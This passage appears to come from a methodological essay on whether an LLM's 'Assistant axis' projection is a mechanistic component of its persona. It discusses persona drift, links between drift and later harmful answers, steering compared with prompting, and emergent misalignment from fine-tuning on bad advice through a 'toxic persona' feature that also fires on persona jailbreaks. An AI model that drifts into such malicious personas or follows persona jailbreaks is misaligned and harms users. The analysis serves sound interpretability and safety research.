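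| | Prompt mentions a pirate | Prompt doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Model should play the pirate | "You are a pirate": 4 | "You are a captain who robs merchant ships": 6 |
| Model should stay the Assistant | "Summarise this letter from a pirate": 17 | "Summarise this letter": 20 |

In this example, mentioning the pirate lowers the projection by 2 or 3, and playing him lowers it by 13 or 14, so most of the effect of "You are a pirate" would come from the performance. If the projection for the summary of the pirate's letter had been 5, the direction would be tracking the topic.

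Quotation is a harder case because the Assistant can recite a pirate's speech at length while remaining the Assistant. If the projection fell during the speech and recovered afterwards, it might reflect whose words the model is writing at that moment. The projection could then be a component of voicing a character for a sentence, though not of being that character throughout the conversation.

The researcher can also keep the words of the answer fixed. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) take an answer that a model wrote under an instruction to show some trait. They run the network over this answer twice, with and without the instruction before it, and subtract the activations. Since the answer is the same in both runs, the difference comes from the instruction. This control probably understates the instruction's effect on a character, because a network given a pirate's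 answer without the instruction may still infer the pirate from the text.

### Drift in conversations without a role prompt

The conversations in which Lu and colleagues observed drift are a better test than role prompts, because the model under study was not given a role or any other instructions before the conversation. For each area of conversation, the researchers wrote five descriptions of users and generated 20 topics for each. They had already derived the axis from single answers to quite different prompts. The fall along the axis in therapy-like and philosophical conversations appeared in all three models under study, whichever model played the user.

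The researchers also grouped the user messages by type and checked which types preceded the lowest projections. These included demands that the model reflect on its own processes, demands that it describe experiences, and disclosures of emotional distress. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the projection high. Requests to write in a particular voice also lowered it, but they are close to role prompts, so a strict test should exclude them.

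When a persona drifts during a conversation, the model hasn't been told to pretend, but the text can still affect the projection. Conversations about grief use different words from conversations about code, and a direction that responded to emotional vocabulary would produce the same curves. The curves also show only the projection, so a researcher using them as a top-down test would need a separate judgement of who is speaking at each turn. The researcher would then compare conversations within one area, such as therapy. If the projection fell in the therapy conversations where the speaker stopped being the Assistant and stayed high in those where it didn't, vocabulary would be a poor explanation.

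The latest user message predicted the level of the next answer's projection much better than it predicted the change from the previous answer's projection (R² of 0.53 to 0.77, against about 0.10). This counts against a simple account of drift in which each message moves the projection up or down by a fixed amount from its current value, because the message would then predict the change well and the level poorly.

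It's less clear that each message sets the level anew. Messages within a conversation resemble one another, so the latest message may predict the level mainly because it indicates what sort of conversation this is. The low figure for the change fits that explanation. Suppose the latest message accounts for 65% of the variance in the level, and the rest is independent noise on each turn. If successive messages were unrelated, the latest one would account for about 32% of the variance in the change. For that share to fall to 10%, the levels predicted from successive messages would need a correlation of about 0.56, which is plausible for two consecutive messages from the same user.

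An intervention could settle whether the last message alone sets the projection. The researcher would end a coding conversation and a therapy conversation with the same message, then compare the projections afterwards. If they differed, something earlier in the conversations would still be affecting them.

### Later harm, and the angel and the demon

Lu and colleagues found a correlation between the projection of a role-prompted opening answer and later harm (*r* of 0.39 to 0.52). A persona account predicts this correlation, but a common cause is a serious alternative explanation. The role prompt stays in place when the harmful question arrives, so it could lower the first projection and separately encourage the harmful answer. Each of the 275 roles appears with ten opening questions, so a researcher could partly control for this by comparing the ten openings within each role. If the openings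 with lower projections led to more harm, the difference between roles couldn't be the reason, although the opening question still might be.

Answers near the Assistant end very rarely preceded harmful ones, while answers far from it preceded both harmful and harmless ones. Lu and colleagues interpret this to mean that leaving the Assistant persona makes it possible, but not inevitable, for the model to take on harmful traits.

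The clearest example of this is their angel and demon, which are about equally far from the Assistant but not equally harmful. Swapping their projections would change almost nothing, because the two are already about equal. Whatever makes the demon more harmful must therefore work mostly through something other than the projection, at least if the averages over the opening answers are a fair guide to the model's state when it receives the harmful question.

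This case doesn't make the projection fail Craver's top-down clause. The clause requires only that some change of character changes the projection, and a change from the Assistant to the demon does. It does count against this projection as a coupled set by itself, and simple geometry gives the direction to add. Let *a* and *d* be the average activations for the angel and the demon, and *v* the axis at unit length:

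⟨*d* − *a*, *v*⟩ = ⟨*d*, *v*⟩ − ⟨*a*, *v*⟩ ≈ 0

The difference between the angel and demon characters is nearly at right angles to the axis. Steering along that difference should turn an angel into a demon while hardly changing the projection onto the axis at that layer. A direct intervention, as well as a prompt, would then break the coupling between the character and the projection.

One pair of roles is weak evidence for a general claim, especially when the researchers picked it as an illustration. The 275 roles form 37,675 pairs. A systematic search would keep the pairs whose projections differ by less than the ordinary variation within a role, and ask judges whether the two roles in each pair sound like different speakers. If a large share did, that would mean the projection measures how far the model has moved from the Assistant but gives little information about which character has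 replaced it.

### How prompted activations differ from steered ones

Prompting also produces the natural activations against which researchers can check a steering experiment. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that a steered activation almost surely matches no prompt's activation exactly. The squared distance between a steered activation and a given prompt's activation is a real-analytic function of the network's weights, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of weights with probability zero. The paper shows that it isn't zero everywhere. Because there are only countably many prompts, the probability of an exact match with any of them is also zero when the weights are randomly initialized. The paper relies on earlier work by Nikolaou and colleagues to extend this to trained networks. The result covers steering vectors computed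 by subtracting averages.

This result does not show that steering can never satisfy Craver and colleagues' matching condition, because matching has to mean being close enough, not identical. Nikolaou and colleagues found that two different prompts also almost surely produce different activations, so if matching required identical activations, "You are a pirate" and "You are a pirate captain" would fail to match each other. Mishra and colleagues leave closeness for future work.

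Their experiments provide a little evidence about closeness. They tried every token in the vocabulary at each position, looking for a prompt that would reproduce a given series of activations. The search recovered the original prompt from ordinary activations, but it failed at the first token when they had steered the activations towards an "evil" persona, in three models of roughly half a billion to a billion parameters. The closest tokens usually spelled the user's original question, which the unsteered model answered normally. However, the search considered only prompts of the same length as that question, so it couldn't have found a role prompt placed before it.

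Heyman and Vandeputte compared the two methods more directly. An instruction to be sycophantic changed the activations of Llama 3.2 3B strongly at some tokens of the answer and hardly at all at others, and they saw the same pattern with other traits and models. Ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. To measure the mismatch, they divided the error in the steered shift by the size of the prompted one:

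error = ‖Δprompt − Δsteer‖ / ‖Δprompt‖

The error is 0 for an exact copy of the prompted state and 1 for no steering. Steering at a single layer raised the average error above 1 at that layer, but the average fell below 1 in later layers. By this measure, steering moved the steered layer further from its prompted state.

A steering coefficient can match a prompt's average effect and still be wrong at every token. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a prompt shifts the projection by 1, 1 and 7 at three tokens, and a researcher steers by the average, 3, at each. The relative errors are 2, 2 and 0.57, with a mean of 1.52. This measure weights errors heavily where the prompt did little, because it divides by the size of the prompt's shift.

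Heyman and Vandeputte also provide a standard for how close two states must be to count as matching, which Craver and colleagues lack. They measured how much the activations differ between several instructions for the same trait. If a steered state differs from a prompted one by no more than these instructions differ from each other, there is a good case that the two match. They then trained steering vectors to imitate prompted activations, with a separate vector at each layer and a strength that could vary by token. From layer 10 onwards, the steered activations were closer to the prompted ones than the activations from equivalent instructions were.

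The table gives average trait scores for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, with each method adjusted so that its answers were as coherent as the prompted ones.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| One layer, fixed strength, difference of averages | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| One layer, fixed strength, trained to imitate | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
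| One layer, strength varies by token, trained | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Every layer, fixed strength, trained | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Every layer, strength varies by token, trained | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

The usual method, a difference of averages at one layer, reached between a third and a half of the prompted score. Varying the strength by token helped, but steering every layer helped more. These prompts therefore seem to work through more than the projection at one middle layer. Lu and colleagues likewise had to cap several layers at once. One direction per layer was enough for these three traits, but it could barely reproduce the prompted activations for some instructions about answer format, so the method doesn't guarantee success with personality.

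A trained direction may work through pathways the network doesn't normally use. This is less of a concern here because the training also penalised departures from the prompted activations in later layers.

### Fine-tuning and the toxic persona

In Baumgartner and Casini's terms, a role prompt changes only the input, while fine-tuning comes closer to changing the phenomenon itself. But fine-tuning still doesn't intervene on the whole independently of its parts. It changes the weights, which produce both the new character and the new activations, so the two again have a common cause. Fine-tuning also strengthens the case for counting the weights as components, because if "the character" means a tendency across all prompts, training can't change it without changing the weights.

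Steering and fine-tuning overlap because adding the same vector at every token has the same effect as changing a bias, a constant that a layer adds to its output. Training could therefore produce a new character by learning a steering vector, so it makes sense to look for one in fine-tuned models.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of wrong advice in a single field, such as health or car maintenance, or on insecure code. These copies then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. To find what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few features. Theirs had 2.1 million features, each with its own direction. They trained the autoencoder on ordinary pre-training text, so they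 did not use role prompts to find the directions.

"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" compares each feature's average activation on 44 questions before and after fine-tuning, and picks the 1,000 features with the largest increases as candidates. It then steers GPT-4o with each candidate and keeps the ten that produce the most misalignment. The strongest, which the paper calls the toxic persona, responds to speech by morally questionable characters in the pre-training text. Steering towards this feature misaligns the original GPT-4o, and steering away from it suppresses misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. The feature is also strongly active on jailbreak prompts that tell the model to adopt a persona, so prompting and fine-tuning, the two top-down ways of changing the character, both change it.

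Part of this result follows from the selection method. Wang and colleagues chose features that fine-tuning had made more active, so the top-ranked feature was bound to be more active in the models used for the ranking. But those nine models were trained on insecure code or obviously wrong advice, and the toxic persona was active in every misaligned model they examined, including those trained on subtly wrong advice. The models trained on subtly wrong advice do test the top-down clause because they weren't used in the ranking, although their advice covered the same fields.

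The study therefore has versions of three of the four conditions for matched experiments. Fine-tuning activates the feature, steering up stimulates it, and steering down inhibits it. The matching condition is the weak point. For each feature, Wang and colleagues used the strongest steering that kept incoherent answers at or below 10%. This rule sets steering strength by when the network's answers break down, which may be well beyond the level that fine-tuning produces. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses the same rule on open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

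A matched version would measure how much fine-tuning raises the feature and steer the original model by that amount. It would then lower the feature in the fine-tuned model only to its original level. It should measure the increase in a model that misbehaves, because Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona's activation rose substantially when as little as 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The feature can therefore rise without the malicious character, at least as far as their 44 questions can detect it.

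The steering experiments also compare models with different weights, which affects what process the feature would be a component of. If the process starts with the choice of training data, the different weights are part of it, and the experiments test whether training affects the answers through the feature. If the activity is playing a malicious character in one answer, the weights are background. The experiments then stimulated and inhibited the feature against different backgrounds, which is how Baumgartner and Casini's counterexample passes every test without being a component. Running both experiments in the same fine-tuned model, with prompts that do and don't bring out the malice, would avoid the problem.

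The malicious character also depends on more than the toxic persona. Steering towards that persona led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, whereas steering towards a feature for sarcasm and satire could produce such errors. Models trained on different data misbehaved in different ways, and no model's pattern of misbehavior matched the pattern produced by steering towards any single feature.

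Fine-tuning can also reverse the change. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. Within 35 steps, almost all the misalignment was gone. If the toxic persona feature's activation falls over the same steps, the feature and the character will have changed together in both directions. If the answers recover while the activation stays high, training has restored the Assistant without lowering this feature.
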